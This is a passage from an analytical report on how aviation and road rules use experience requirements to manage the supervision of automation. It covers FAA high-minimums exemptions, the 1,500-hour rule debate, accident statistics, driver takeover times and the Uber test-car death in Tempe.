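Airlines have asked the FAA to accept automation and other precautions in place of the higher minimums. In January 2001 the agency granted an exemption from these minimums to members of the Air Transport Association, the US airlines' trade body, and to similar operators. According to the FAA (2001), captains in their first 100 hours on a type could use lower minimums set by the exemption if they satisfied the rule by an approved "alternative means". The exemption covered the ban on Category II minimums as well as the extra 100 feet and half mile. Its number, 5549E, suggests that the FAA had already renewed or amended it several times. The agency's published summary does not specify the alternative means or the lower minimums, or explain the decision.

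In a later petition, Omni Air International, a charter airline, asked to replace the higher minimums with three precautions, according to the FAA (2012). Its new captains would have to use the automatic landing and approach equipment, stay within a crosswind limit, and stay within a limit on how slippery the runway could be, at both destination and alternate airports. The FAA's notice did not include a decision.

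The crosswind and runway limits make Omni's proposal stronger than one that relied on autoland alone, because they would make it easier for a newcomer to take over if the autopilot failed near the ground. A strong crosswind makes it harder to keep the aircraft lined up, and a slippery runway makes it harder to stop. However, the limits would not help the newcomer notice the failure, and the published summary does not mention extra training for that.

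A crosswind limit may also be a smaller concession than it appears. The FAA's standard authorisation for Category II and III approaches already limits every crew to a crosswind of 15 knots, or the aircraft's own limit if that is lower. If Omni's limit was similar, it would have restricted new captains more on Category I approaches but added little on Category II and III approaches.

The FAA's *Criteria for Approval of Category III Weather Minima* (1999) allows the FAA inspector responsible for an airline to authorise credit towards the high-minimums requirement and required jet experience. The credit must be consistent with existing exemptions for Category III qualification. The passage, headed "Credit for 'High Limit Captains'", gives no number of hours or landings and misprints the rule's number as 121.562. It shows that by 1999 the agency accepted that qualifying for the most automated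 landings could count towards the experience requirements, although pilots had no general right under the passage to substitute autoland training for hours.

The high-minimums rule can also affect whether a flight may depart. Some airlines hold a different exemption, number 3585, that lets them send a flight when the forecast for the destination is below the usual minimums, with visibility as low as half the minimum for the approach. Mesaba Airlines' FAA inspectors asked whether this exemption applied to high-minimums captains, and the FAA answered in *Legal Interpretation of Application of Exemption 3585* (2010) that it did not. The agency reads exemptions narrowly, and this one did not mention the high-minimums rule, 121.652.

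For an approach with a visibility minimum of half a mile, the exemption could allow a flight to leave with a forecast visibility of a quarter of a mile. With a high-minimums captain, the forecast would have to be at least one mile, so the airline might have to delay the flight or find another captain. This helps explain why airlines want relief from the rule.

In another petition, the cargo airline 21 Air asked to combine its pilots' hours on the Boeing 757 and 767, so that captains could reach 100 hours by flying either aircraft, according to the FAA (2025). This is reasonable if captains mostly need to learn the cockpit and its automation, because the two aircraft have very similar cockpits and share a common type rating. It is less convincing for hand-flying, since the 767 is wider and usually heavier. Hours on another type should count only when its automation behaves the same way, because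 pilots in the Nagoya and San Francisco accidents may have relied on habits from a previous aircraft.

### Qualifying for low-visibility landings

The FAA uses training and tests, as well as hours, to decide who may fly Category II and III approaches. *OpSpec/MSpec/LOA C060, Category II and Category III Instrument Approach and Landing Operations* (2017) contains the FAA's standard authorisation for airlines. Both pilots must complete the airline's approved training, and a check pilot or an FAA inspector must find them qualified. The authorisation sets no minimum number of hours, but a captain new to the type who passes the Category III test in a simulator may still have to wait for the 100 hours, or an exemption, before using Category III minimums with passengers on board. The FAA's *N 8900.740* announced a further mandatory revision of the authorisation.

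The FAA's 1999 criteria also recommend that pilots who have trained only in a simulator make some landings on normal airline flights. The number depends on the equipment.

| System | Landings on airline flights before Category III | Recent practice |
|---|---|---|
| Autoland | One, in weather no worse than Category II | Autoland use or training at least once a year |
| Head-up display | Ten by the captain | Use or training by the pilot flying at least every 90 days |

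A head-up display projects flight guidance onto a transparent screen in front of the pilot, who follows it by hand to the runway. Because the quality of the landing depends on the pilot's control of the aircraft, ten practice landings and frequent use are reasonable. A pilot using autoland may not need any landings on airline flights if the training used a simulator that is realistic enough and that the FAA has accepted for that system. The FAA's 2018 circular on all-weather operations, which now covers this subject, still has separate provisions for automatic and manual systems on landings during airline flights.

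These numbers fit the view that autoland reduces the need for practice, but only practice at landing. A normal automatic landing shows the captain what the system does when it works. At the rate in Norden's article, the one required landing has about a 0.7 percent chance of being unsuccessful. Requiring ten would raise the chance of seeing at least one failure to only about 7 percent, so more landings would be an inefficient way to teach pilots to recognise failures.

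The simulator is the obvious place to teach this, and the 1999 criteria call for training in aircraft and ground system failures. They also recommend that refresher courses emphasise warnings that pilots rarely see on normal flights. The recommended tests for autoland and for head-up displays both include a landing and a go-around from low height, but only pilots flying manually with a head-up display must also respond to a failure. An autoland pilot could therefore pass the minimum test without showing that they can notice when the automation goes wrong.

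The FAA allows credit for a Category III qualification on another aircraft, but warns that training must cover subtle differences between the types that could lead a pilot to misunderstand the new one. This approach is more precise than the high-minimums rule, which treats a move between two similar Boeings the same as a move from a Boeing to an Airbus.

All US airline pilots must also make three takeoffs and landings in the aircraft type every 90 days to stay in practice. They can make all three landings by hand in good weather, so a pilot can meet this requirement without having recently supervised an automatic landing. The yearly autoland requirement partly makes up for this.

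European guidance has treated automation differently. Under EASA's 2012 guidance, captains new to a type were expected to complete 50 hours or 20 flights on it before starting Category II or III operations. After that, captains landing by hand or with a head-up display on a Category II approach had to add 100 metres to the required visual range, usually until they reached 100 hours or 40 flights, but captains using autoland did not. Unlike under the US rule, flights could replace hours completely, although a long-haul captain could reach 50 hours in about six flights. These figures predate EASA's 2022 revision of its low-visibility rules.

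### Pairing new pilots

A crew's experience includes the first officer's hours as well as the captain's. On 15 November 1987, Continental Airlines flight 1713 crashed while taking off from Denver in snow, killing 28 people. The captain had 33 hours in command of the DC-9, and the first officer had 36 hours on the type. The NTSB listed the lack of controls on newly qualified crews as a contributing factor and recommended that airlines stop pairing two inexperienced pilots.

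In 1995 the FAA began requiring at least one of the two pilots to have 75 hours of airline flying on the aircraft type, explaining that accidents had made the rule changes necessary. The agency can allow exceptions, for example when an airline introduces a new aircraft and none of its pilots have the hours. That exception may be unavoidable, but it suspends the protection while all the airline's pilots are new to the aircraft.

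The rule also requires the captain to make the takeoffs and landings in certain situations if the first officer has fewer than 100 hours in that role on the aircraft type, unless the captain is a check pilot. These situations include low visibility, slippery runways, crosswinds above 15 knots, reported windshear, and flights at airports that the FAA or the airline has designated as special.

Together, these requirements can assign a landing to the pilot with less experience in the aircraft. A captain with 30 hours on the type may fly with a first officer who has 90, because one of them has more than 75. If the crosswind is 20 knots, the captain must land, even though the first officer has three times as many hours on the type. The captain does have authority over the flight and usually more total experience.

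A more experienced pilot can watch for mistakes while the less experienced one flies, but when the captain takes over the landing in difficult weather, a newcomer has to monitor it. The rule that the captain takes over makes sense if poor handling is the main danger. It helps less if the main danger is that neither pilot notices a problem with the automation.

The 1995 package also introduced consolidation, which the FAA defines as increasing proficiency in new knowledge and skills through practice and practical experience. Pilots normally have to fly 100 hours on the type within 120 days of qualifying. The deadline keeps them from forgetting much of their simulator training before they fly the aircraft regularly. The high-minimums rule has no such deadline, so a captain could satisfy it by flying 100 hours over two years.

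A pairing rule offers some protection against a problem that only an experienced pilot would recognise, but 75 hours is a low requirement. The crews at Amsterdam and San Francisco would have met it easily, because each included an experienced instructor. Jarvis's results suggest that airlines could make pairing more effective by assigning the monitoring pilot specific things to watch, such as speed and thrust.

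### One pilot supervising alone

All these rules assume two pilots, which is the minimum for US airlines. Manufacturers and regulators have considered using fewer. In extended minimum-crew operations, one pilot would fly alone during cruise while the other rested, and both would be at the controls for takeoff and landing. In single-pilot operations, only one pilot would be on board.

The economic case for having only one pilot on duty in cruise is strongest on long flights, which now carry three or four pilots so they can take turns resting. Under this arrangement, a crew of two might be enough. Supporters also argue that cruise involves little work and that better automation could watch the aircraft, warn the pilot and keep flying if the pilot was incapacitated. Boredom wouldn't affect an automatic monitor, which could also check values that both pilots tend to overlook.

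The main argument against letting one pilot fly alone while the other rests is that the second pilot is also a check on the first. A colleague can notice a wrong altitude setting, question a decision or see that the other pilot has fallen asleep. When something fails, a lone pilot also has to fly, diagnose the problem and handle the radio. The resting colleague might need several minutes to return to the cockpit, wake up fully and understand the problem, while the FAA's autopilot tests allow three seconds for a pilot to react in cruise.

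The objection is stronger for approaches than for cruise, because the aircraft is closer to the ground and the pilot has more to do. Extended minimum-crew operations would keep both pilots for the approach, but one of them might have slept until shortly before the descent. Single-pilot operations would remove the second pilot, so pairing rules would have no purpose and a captain new to the type would have nobody on board who knew the aircraft better.

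Experience requirements could be stricter for a pilot flying alone, but they could not replace everything a second pilot does. A captain with 5,000 hours on the type can still fall ill, misread a display or focus on the wrong problem. The Amsterdam accident, which happened with three people in the cockpit, shows that a second pilot does not guarantee safety, but it is a weak reason to fly with only one.

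EASA commissioned research on extended minimum-crew operations and published its conclusions in 2025. The researchers found that, with current cockpit designs, one pilot in cruise could not be shown to be as safe as two. Their concerns included fatigue, incapacitation, grogginess after waking, the loss of cross-checking, and toilet breaks. EASA did not permanently rule out smaller crews, but it turned first to whether more advanced cockpits could improve safety with two pilots. This would also test the new monitoring systems while a second pilot was still there to catch their errors.

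## Statistical studies of flight hours and accidents

Experience rules are based on the assumption that pilots with more flight hours have fewer accidents. Statistics on total career hours mostly support this, up to a point. That doesn't by itself show that requiring a set number of hours prevents accidents, because the requirement also changes how pilots spend their early careers and how many of them airlines can hire. The best-known example is the US 1,500-hour rule, which Congress ordered after a crash in which both pilots already had more than 1,500 hours.

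### Accident counts and accident rates

Suppose a country has 9,000 private pilots, who have 48 accidents in a year. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Pilots' total hours | Pilots | Hours each flies in a year | Accidents | Accidents per 1,000 pilots | Accidents per 100,000 hours flown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 350 | 6,000 | 50 | 24 | 4 | 8 |
| 350 to 1,000 | 2,000 | 100 | 16 | 8 | 8 |
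| Over 1,000 | 1,000 | 200 | 8 | 8 | 4 |

As a group, the newest pilots have three times as many accidents as the most experienced pilots. They have the fewest accidents per pilot, because they fly so little. Of these figures, only the accident rate per hour flown measures how risky an hour of flying is. The newest pilots' hourly rate is twice that of the most experienced pilots and the same as that of the middle group.

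Hours flown are hard to measure outside the airlines. The FAA's *General Aviation Safety Fact Sheet* (2025) gives an estimated 0.68 fatal accidents per 100,000 hours in 2024 for general aviation, which is mostly private and business flying. But the agency estimates those hours from a survey of aircraft operators, and GAO, the US Congress's audit office, has criticised the survey's methods.

Even a correct accident rate does not show that experience makes pilots safer. GAO found that home-built aircraft accounted for 21 percent of fatal accidents in the categories it reviewed but only 4 percent of the hours, while corporate flights accounted for about 1 percent of the accidents and 14 percent of the hours. Home-built aircraft therefore had dozens of times as many fatal accidents per hour as corporate flights. If pilots with many hours tend to fly corporate jets, their accident rate will be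 much lower for reasons that have little to do with their experience.

### The "killing zone"

In his 2001 book *The Killing Zone*, the flight instructor and researcher Paul Craig argued that private pilots are at greatest risk between about 50 and 350 total hours. He suggested that pilots at this stage are confident because they have mastered the basics, but have little experience of rare, difficult situations. The third edition draws on 40 years of accident data and reaches the same conclusion, according to General Aviation News' *The Killing Zone Updated* (2026).

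Craig's original evidence was a count of accidents. In *Predicting Accident Rates From General Aviation Pilot Total Flight Hours* (2015), FAA researcher Knecht tested whether the count peaked at 50 to 350 hours simply because many pilots have that much experience. The study used records of 67,687 US pilots from January 2003 to August 2007, of whom 1,868 had an accident that caused serious or fatal injuries. Among instrument-rated pilots, who are qualified to fly in cloud, the number of accidents at each level of experience closely followed the number of pilots at that level who had no accident (r = 0.845). The number of pilots could explain about 71 percent of the variation in the accident counts. Counting more accidents would not solve this problem, because the data would still leave out pilots who had none.

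Knecht then divided the number of accidents in each 100-hour band by the number of pilots in that band and fitted a smooth curve to the resulting rates. The published equations give these values.

| Total hours | Yearly chance of a serious or fatal accident, no instrument rating | The same, with an instrument rating |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.29 percent | 0.11 percent |
| 250 | 0.68 percent | 0.23 percent |
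| 500 | 0.95 percent | 0.88 percent |
| 800 | 0.83 percent | 1.21 percent |
| 2,000 | 0.40 percent | 0.58 percent |
| 5,000 | 0.26 percent | 0.15 percent |

There does seem to be a period of higher risk, but it comes later and lasts much longer than Craig proposed. Knecht concluded that the risk may stay fairly high well beyond 2,000 hours. The curves peak at about 500 and 830 hours, both outside Craig's range. However, the exact position of the peaks is uncertain. The sample had few pilots with higher hours, so Knecht considered the predictions fairly reliable only up to about 250 hours for pilots without an instrument rating and 500 for those with one.

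Another difficulty is that Knecht divided by the number of pilots rather than by the hours they flew, and treated pilots as if they all flew the same amount in a year, while acknowledging that they do not. The study's totals show how much this can affect the results.

| | No instrument rating | Instrument rating |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots | 39,327 | 28,360 |
| Estimated hours flown per pilot in a year | 67 | 275 |
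| Accidents per 1,000 pilots in a year | 5.7 | 6.3 |
| Accidents per 100,000 hours flown | 8.5 | 2.3 |

The two groups have similar accident rates per pilot, but the instrument-rated pilots have about a quarter as many accidents per hour flown. If pilots with 2,000 total hours also fly more each year than pilots with 200, some of the risk that Knecht found among pilots with more total hours comes from their flying more each year, and the risk per hour falls sooner than the curves suggest.

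The study covers pilots who fly mostly small aircraft, and it uses total flight hours as a single measure of all kinds of experience. It therefore provides little evidence about a captain with 10,000 hours who is new to an airliner.

### Professional pilots

Li, Baker and colleagues (2003) provide a better comparison for airlines in *Age, Flight Experience, and Risk of Crash Involvement*. From 1987 to 1997, they followed 3,306 pilots of small scheduled airliners and air taxis who were 45 to 54 years old at the start. The pilots flew 12.9 million hours and had 66 crashes, or 5.1 per million hours.

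After adjustment for age, pilots who started the study with 5,000 to 9,999 flight hours had a 57 percent lower risk of crashing than those who started with fewer. The estimate is imprecise because there were so few crashes, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 13 to 79 percent lower. The benefit levelled off at about 10,000 hours.

The study by Li and colleagues is the strongest evidence here that experience protects professional pilots, because it followed a defined group and measured how much they flew. But the "less experienced" pilots were at least 45 and could have had several thousand hours. The study compares experienced professionals with very experienced ones, so it doesn't show the accident risk at 250 or 1,500 hours. The pilots also flew an average of about 3,900 hours each during the study. Someone who started with 4,000 hours could have finished with nearly 8,000 and still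 been counted as less experienced, which would tend to hide part of any benefit from experience.

Selection could exaggerate the benefit instead. Pilots who fly badly, have a serious accident or fail a medical examination may leave the profession before they reach 10,000 hours. Those who remain would then be safer on average even if flying had taught them nothing. Li and colleagues also found that crash risk stayed fairly stable as the pilots grew older, and they suspected a similar effect, since those in poor health had probably stopped flying. Senior pilots may also get better aircraft and easier routes, which would exaggerate the benefit too.

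The NTSB's *A Review of Flightcrew-Involved, Major Accidents of U.S. Air Carriers* (1994) examined 37 accidents at large US airlines from 1978 to 1990 in which the agency had cited the crew's actions as a cause or contributing factor. The captains had a median of 14,000 total flight hours and the first officers 5,110. But 17 of the 32 first officers whose employment history was available were in their first year in that position at the airline.

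To see whether the first officers in the accidents were unusually inexperienced, the NTSB collected the hours of 1,649 first officers who flew for four airlines on a random day in 1993. Those in the accidents had less experience in their position and aircraft type than first officers at one major airline, but about the same as those at another. The comparison was inconclusive. It also compared first officers in accidents from the 1980s with those flying in 1993, after years of changes in hiring.

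The NTSB found a clearer difference in how long the two pilots had worked together. In 7 of the 16 accidents for which this was known (44 percent), they were on their first flight as a crew. The NTSB estimated that 2.8 to 10.5 percent of flights at the four airlines had a newly paired crew. Investigators may have been more likely to record the pairing when it was new, but even if none of the other 21 crews were on their first flight together, the share would be 19 percent. Two veteran pilots can be new to each other, so total flight hours do not measure this kind of inexperience.

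In 31 of the 37 accidents, one pilot failed to notice or challenge the other's mistake. The study did not count failures to supervise the autopilot separately.

### Colgan Air flight 3407

Colgan Air flight 3407 crashed near Buffalo, New York, on 12 February 2009, killing all 49 people on board and one person on the ground, according to *Strong Pilot Training Standards Keep Our Skies Safe* by the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), the pilots' union.

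The Q400 turboprop was on autopilot as it approached the airport. With the engines near idle, the autopilot raised the nose to hold the altitude, and the speed fell. The pilots did not react until a stall warning shook the control columns and the autopilot disconnected. The captain then pulled back when he should have lowered the nose, and the aircraft stalled. The NTSB blamed the captain's response and listed the crew's failure to monitor the airspeed as a contributing factor. Thirteen days later, the Turkish Airlines aircraft at Amsterdam lost speed on autopilot in much the same way.

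| | Total hours | Hours on the Q400 |
|---|---|---|
| Captain | 3,379 | 111 |
| First officer | 2,244 | 774 |

A minimum of 1,500 total hours would not have disqualified either pilot. The captain's 111 hours on the type are more striking, since that is just above the level at which the high-minimums restriction ends. One accident can't show whether this inexperience mattered, and the captain's mistake was in basic stall recovery, which all pilots learn long before they join an airline.

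### The 1,500-hour rule

Congress responded with the Airline Safety and Federal Aviation Administration Extension Act of 2010, which required first officers to hold an airline transport pilot certificate. This is the highest US licence and normally takes 1,500 flight hours. Captains already needed one, but before the law an airline could hire a first officer with 250 hours, according to AviationPros' *New-Hire Pilots Should Have at Least 1,500 Hours of Flight Time* (2010).

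The law allowed the FAA to credit military flying and aviation degrees, and the agency's 2013 rule created a restricted certificate that lets pilots with either work as first officers with fewer hours. According to GAO's *Aviation Workforce* (2026), the degree routes also require pilots to have trained for their commercial certificate and instrument rating at the college's approved flight school.

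| Background | Hours required |
|---|---|
| No qualifying degree or military training | 1,500 |
| Two-year aviation degree, or four-year degree with 30 to 59 semester hours of aviation courses | 1,250 |
| Four-year aviation degree with at least 60 semester hours of aviation courses | 1,000 |
| Military pilot training | 750 |

The FAA thus accepts that structured training can replace up to half of the hours. The dispute since then has been over how much more credit to allow and for which training.

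ALPA argues for keeping the hours requirement on the grounds that real-world flying teaches judgment that a course cannot. In ALPA's *First Officer Qualification Regulations Must Not Be Eroded*, Tim Canoll, then the union's president, gave the example of a pilot who faces turbulence, changing weather, a busy radio frequency and an engine malfunction all at once. He argued that simulators are good for practising procedures but can't reproduce that complexity. An FAA advisory committee, which ALPA co-chaired, also supported a minimum number of hours.

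The union also says that US airline accidents killed nearly 1,100 people in the 20 years before the change, and that the fatality rate fell by 99.8 percent between 2010 and 2024 (ALPA, 2026). The American magazine Reason reports that ALPA's president used the figure in a letter to a senator who had supported more credit for simulator time.

The safety improvement is real, but the 1,500-hour requirement does not explain its timing well. Canoll (2018) told Congress that no passenger had died in a US passenger airline accident since 2009. That period includes more than four years before the requirement took effect in 2013. Some airlines may have become more selective once the law passed, but most of their first officers in those years had been hired under the old rules.

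The law also led to better stall training and stricter limits on working hours, and the 2013 rule made new airline pilots take a course that includes simulator training. Meanwhile, airlines kept improving their aircraft, warning systems and use of flight data. Nobody can tell from the total number of deaths how much each change contributed. ALPA's comparison stops just before January 2025, when a regional jet and an army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people. That collision likewise does not show that the hours rule failed.

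Canoll also compared the United States with the rest of the world, which had 81 fatal passenger accidents in the same nine years. That figure covers countries with very different airports, aircraft and regulators, and he did not divide it by the number of flights. Western Europe would be a fairer comparison. Its airlines have long hired first officers with a few hundred hours and also have very few fatal accidents.

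### The regional airlines' objections

Most new US airline pilots start at regional airlines, which fly smaller aircraft for the major ones. The regional airlines' trade body, the Regional Airline Association, rejects the union's account of the accident record and wants the FAA to approve more structured training routes. It quotes the FAA as saying it could not find a measurable relationship between the 1,500-hour requirement and accidents.

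The NTSB's 1994 figures illustrate the FAA's difficulty. The least experienced first officer in that study had 1,800 total hours and the least experienced captain 4,028, so the 1,500-hour rule would have excluded none of the pilots whose hours were on record. This weakens the case for the rule, but it does not show that pilots with 300 hours are just as safe. If few such pilots were flying for large airlines at the time, few could have been in accidents.

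The association's other main argument is that airports are losing flights. Its president, Black (2026), told Congress that regional airlines had parked more than a quarter of their fleet for lack of pilots. In May 2026, 193 airports still had less service than in May 2019, and 14 had lost it entirely. Black added that people drive when flights disappear, and 39,254 people died on US roads in 2024.

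A pilot qualification rule could make each flight slightly safer and still increase total deaths if it moved enough travellers onto the roads. This is a serious objection to judging the rule by airline deaths alone. The size of the effect depends on how many flights the rule itself removed, which is unclear. GAO lists changes to pilot qualification among the reasons for reduced service to small communities, alongside higher costs, larger aircraft and falling local populations.

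After the pandemic, the major airlines hired so many pilots from regional airlines that captains became especially scarce there. Some people GAO interviewed said regional airlines could still find first officers with enough hours, but the association said both captains and first officers were in short supply. Regional airlines raised first-year pay from about $52 an hour in 2021 to $93 in 2024, and by 2025 the airlines GAO spoke to said pilot numbers no longer limited their schedules. Black expects shortages to return as pilots retire, but the summary of recommendations in the June 2026 testimony includes better student loans and veterans' benefits and does not include a reduction in required flight hours.

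Congress came close to changing the flight-hour requirement in its 2024 aviation law but left it unchanged. According to ALPA (2024), the union helped remove a House provision that would have given credit for simulator training. ALPA and two senators also opposed a Senate proposal to cut the requirement by 250 hours for pilots who completed a short course.

Congress ordered the FAA to set up an Enhanced Qualification Program by November 2024 for pilots seeking the restricted airline transport pilot certificate. Its national curriculum was to include cockpit automation, standard procedures and simulator training on a particular aircraft. As of February 2026, the FAA had not published the requirements or a date for publishing them, and in April GAO recommended that it set a date. The 1,500-hour rule and its reduced-hour routes remained in force.

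### Training results and competency-based licences

Because accidents are so rare, researchers have also compared how new pilots perform in training. The Pilot Source Study, published by university researchers in 2010, examined the records of 2,156 new pilots at six US regional airlines. Those who did best tended to have an aviation degree from an accredited programme and experience as a flight instructor. They also tended to have between 500 and 1,000 flight hours when hired, and pilots with more hours did not do better.

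This is evidence against treating hours as a simple measure of readiness, but the airlines' hiring choices may have affected the results. They may have accepted a pilot with 600 hours only if the rest of the application was excellent. Among pilots with 3,000 hours, the strongest may already have gone to better-paid jobs. Doing well in a training course also doesn't show that a pilot will notice a rare failure two years later.

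The result for instructors is interesting because they spend their working hours watching someone else fly and deciding when to take over, which is more like supervising an autopilot than most ways of building hours are. But a student makes mistakes on every flight, while an autopilot almost never does.

Competency-based training requires pilots to demonstrate specific skills instead of completing a set number of hours. The main example is the multi-crew pilot licence, which ICAO introduced in 2006. It trains beginners to be first officers on a particular airliner and has them work in two-pilot crews from early on. It requires at least 240 hours, many of which can be in a simulator, so a graduate may join an airline with far less than a sixth of the real flying that the standard US route requires.

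| | What it measures well | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum hours | Time spent in real aircraft | Whether the pilot learned anything relevant to airliners |
| Competency-based training | Skills that an instructor can define and test | Problems that nobody thought to include in the test |

Accident rates cannot yet show which training approach is safer. Multi-crew graduates fly with experienced captains, often at airlines that select and train them carefully, so a good record would also reflect the captains and the airlines. Simulator checks with unexpected faults would be a better test, especially if the examiners did not know how each pilot had trained.

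Test results aren't a perfect guide either. The NTSB's study had records for both pilots in 15 of its accidents. Seven of those captains and five of those first officers had previously failed at least one airline examination or check, though all had later passed. The NTSB had no comparable figure for pilots without accidents, and it warned that examiners' judgments and airlines' standards vary.

### Testing the 100-hour limit for new captains

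None of these studies tests the rule that a US captain needs 100 hours on a new type before using ordinary landing minimums. The NTSB study comes closest. It found that 5 of 29 first officers had fewer than 100 hours in their position on the type, but it did not compare accident rates below and above that level. For captains, this figure was available in only 20 of the 37 cases, and the lowest was 64 hours.

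Accidents alone would rarely provide enough data to show whether captains new to an aircraft type are more dangerous. Suppose 5,000 US captains change type each year, and airlines have one fatal accident for every five million flight hours. The captains' first 100 hours on the new type would total 500,000 hours a year, with one fatal accident a decade. If new captains were twice as dangerous as others, there would be two a decade. Researchers would need generations of data to be confident of the difference, and most of those accidents would probably have nothing to do with supervising an autopilot.

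Flight recorder data would be more practical to study. If each of those captains flew 40 approaches in the first 100 hours, that would be 200,000 approaches a year. At the rate in the Flight Safety Foundation's study, 7,000 to 8,000 of them would be unstable. Airlines could compare how often approaches are unstable, and how quickly crews correct them, at 50, 100, 200 and 500 hours on the type.

A study of unstable approaches by new captains would have to allow for the 100-hour rule, because captains who reach 100 hours can start flying approaches in worse weather. A rise in unstable approaches at that point might come from the weather, and a steady rate might hide an improvement in skill. Comparing only approaches flown in good visibility would avoid most of this problem. Among those, comparing approaches flown on autopilot with approaches flown by hand would help show whether new captains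 are worse at supervising the automation or only at flying the aircraft themselves.

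## Supervising and taking over automated cars

Drivers have no equivalent of the 100-hour rule for US airline captains. Someone with an ordinary licence can buy a car that steers itself and switch the system on within minutes.

The driver's duties depend on the level of automation, which SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades from 0 to 5. At Level 2, or partial automation, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road the whole time and step in when needed, whether or not the car gives a warning. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) and Ford's BlueCruise work this way, although BlueCruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on some roads. At Level 3, or conditional automation, the car monitors the road, and the driver may do something else but must take over when the car signals. This signal is called a takeover request, and the time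 left before the car reaches the limit of what it can handle is called the time budget.

A pilot supervising an automatic approach has a job much like the Level 2 driver's, but with more time to react. At 200 feet, the pilot is about 16 seconds from the ground. A driver at 70 mph covers about 100 feet per second and may have only a few seconds to react when coming up behind a stopped car. The driver's emergency response is simpler, since braking is usually safe and an aircraft cannot stop in the air. But pilots know which minutes of a flight are the most dangerous and have a colleague watching, while a driver is often alone and can meet a hazard at any point in a long trip.

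### How long drivers take to respond

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The studies date from 2000 to 2018, so they are better evidence about drivers than about present-day cars. Takeover time was the time from the request, or from the hazard if there was no request, until the driver first braked, steered or pressed a button.

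Drivers took an average of 2.72 seconds to take over, in which time a car at 70 mph travels about 280 feet. The averages in individual experiments ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, largely because the tasks were so different. Drivers took 0.87 seconds in one experiment where they had to brake for a bright red stop sign, and nearly 20 seconds in another that gave them a 60-second countdown.

The table shows how much the average changed when experimenters varied one condition and kept the others the same.

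| Condition | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Long time budget instead of a short one | 1.35 seconds slower |
| Holding a phone or other device | 1.33 seconds slower |
| Eyes closed beforehand instead of alert | 1.19 seconds slower |
| Sound or vibration instead of a visual signal alone | 1.41 seconds faster |
| Second takeover instead of the first | 1.00 second faster |
| Takeover request instead of none | 0.58 seconds faster |
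| Driver could see the request coming | 0.54 seconds faster |

The figures for closed eyes, type of signal and anticipation each come from five or fewer studies. The first row shows that drivers take over more slowly when they have more time. They check the mirrors or adjust their seat before taking the wheel, so a slow takeover may only mean that the driver had time to spare.

The average response time is also a poor guide to safety because crashes come from the drivers who respond most slowly. Some drivers in these experiments never responded, and the averages leave them out. Nearly all of the 129 studies used simulators and only five used real cars. In 92 of them, the same people were tested under more than one condition. Like the pilots in the autopilot experiments, many of these drivers probably expected a problem.

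Later research has not settled how long drivers need. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a systematic review, repeats the 2.72-second average but adds that times in real cars can differ substantially from those in simulators. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) cites an experiment by Eriksson and Stanton in which non-emergency takeovers took from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds. Eriksson and Stanton argued that researchers should report the full range instead of a single typical value. A ten-second time budget is well above the average but would still be too short for some of those drivers.

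### From touching the wheel to regaining control

Several of the experiments counted the takeover as complete once the driver turned the steering wheel two degrees or pressed the brake pedal a tenth of the way. A driver startled by an alarm can do either before understanding what is wrong.

To take over safely, a driver has to look up, work out what the traffic is doing, get their hands and feet into position, choose between braking and steering, and act without causing another crash. Zhang and colleagues cite studies in which drivers with little time or a heavy mental workload reacted quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard. Besides reaction time, researchers therefore measure things such as how sharply the car swerves and how close it comes to the obstacle.

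Drivers can control a car poorly for some time after taking the wheel. In a 2014 simulator study by Natasha Merat and colleagues, drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily after the automation switched off. Most were presumably safe enough on an open road during that time, but the same unsteadiness would matter much more in a narrow lane through roadworks, where an automated car might also hand control back to the driver.

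### Practice, driving experience and trust

The one-second gain on the second takeover is the clearest evidence that practice helps drivers. Part of it is probably expectation, since drivers who could anticipate a request were also about half a second faster. The rest may be skill in switching between tasks. Zhang and colleagues concluded that preparing and training drivers deserved more effort than designing new kinds of alert. Their results do not show whether the gain lasts for months, as it would need to for a driver who gets one urgent request a year.

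There is less evidence on general driving experience. The meta-analysis coded 18 features of each study, including the drivers' average age, but not how long they had been driving. Age had no consistent effect. In a 2016 simulator study, Wright and colleagues found that experienced drivers regained awareness of the situation sooner than inexperienced ones after the automation handed over control. This is plausible because experienced drivers know where to look for hazards, though this knowledge helps only once they are looking.

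Experience with the automation itself can have the opposite effect. Reagan and colleagues, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety and MIT, lent cars to a small group of volunteers for four weeks. By the end, drivers of a Volvo that kept itself centred in the lane were more than twice as likely as at the start to show signs of disengagement, such as using a phone or taking both hands off the wheel. This looks like the automation complacency seen in the simulator experiments.

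This makes a proposal backed by Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, look risky. *NHTSA looking into Tesla's possible removal of FSD alerts for some drivers* (Bishop, 2023) reports that Musk agreed with a Twitter user that drivers with more than 10,000 miles on Full Self-Driving should not get reminders to keep their hands on the wheel. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator, looked into the plan. It would have removed a safeguard from the drivers most likely to have stopped checking the system, whereas aviation uses experience requirements to restrict newcomers.

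### The test-car death in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an automated test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo SUV fitted with Uber's experimental driving system, and an Uber employee sat in the driver's seat to supervise it. The account below comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

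| Seconds before impact | Automated system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Driving at about 44 mph | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the pedestrian and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other", and predicts no collision | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, still outside the car's path | Looking down |
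| 1.5 | Sees an unknown object partly in its lane and plans to steer around it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognises that a collision is imminent and holds back braking for one second | Looks up at about this time |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Starts to steer |

The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact. By the definition in most takeover experiments, she had taken over before it.

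The system had the pedestrian in view for more than five seconds but never correctly predicted her path. Its designers had not allowed for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time the system reclassified her, it also discarded her earlier positions, so it treated her as a new object.
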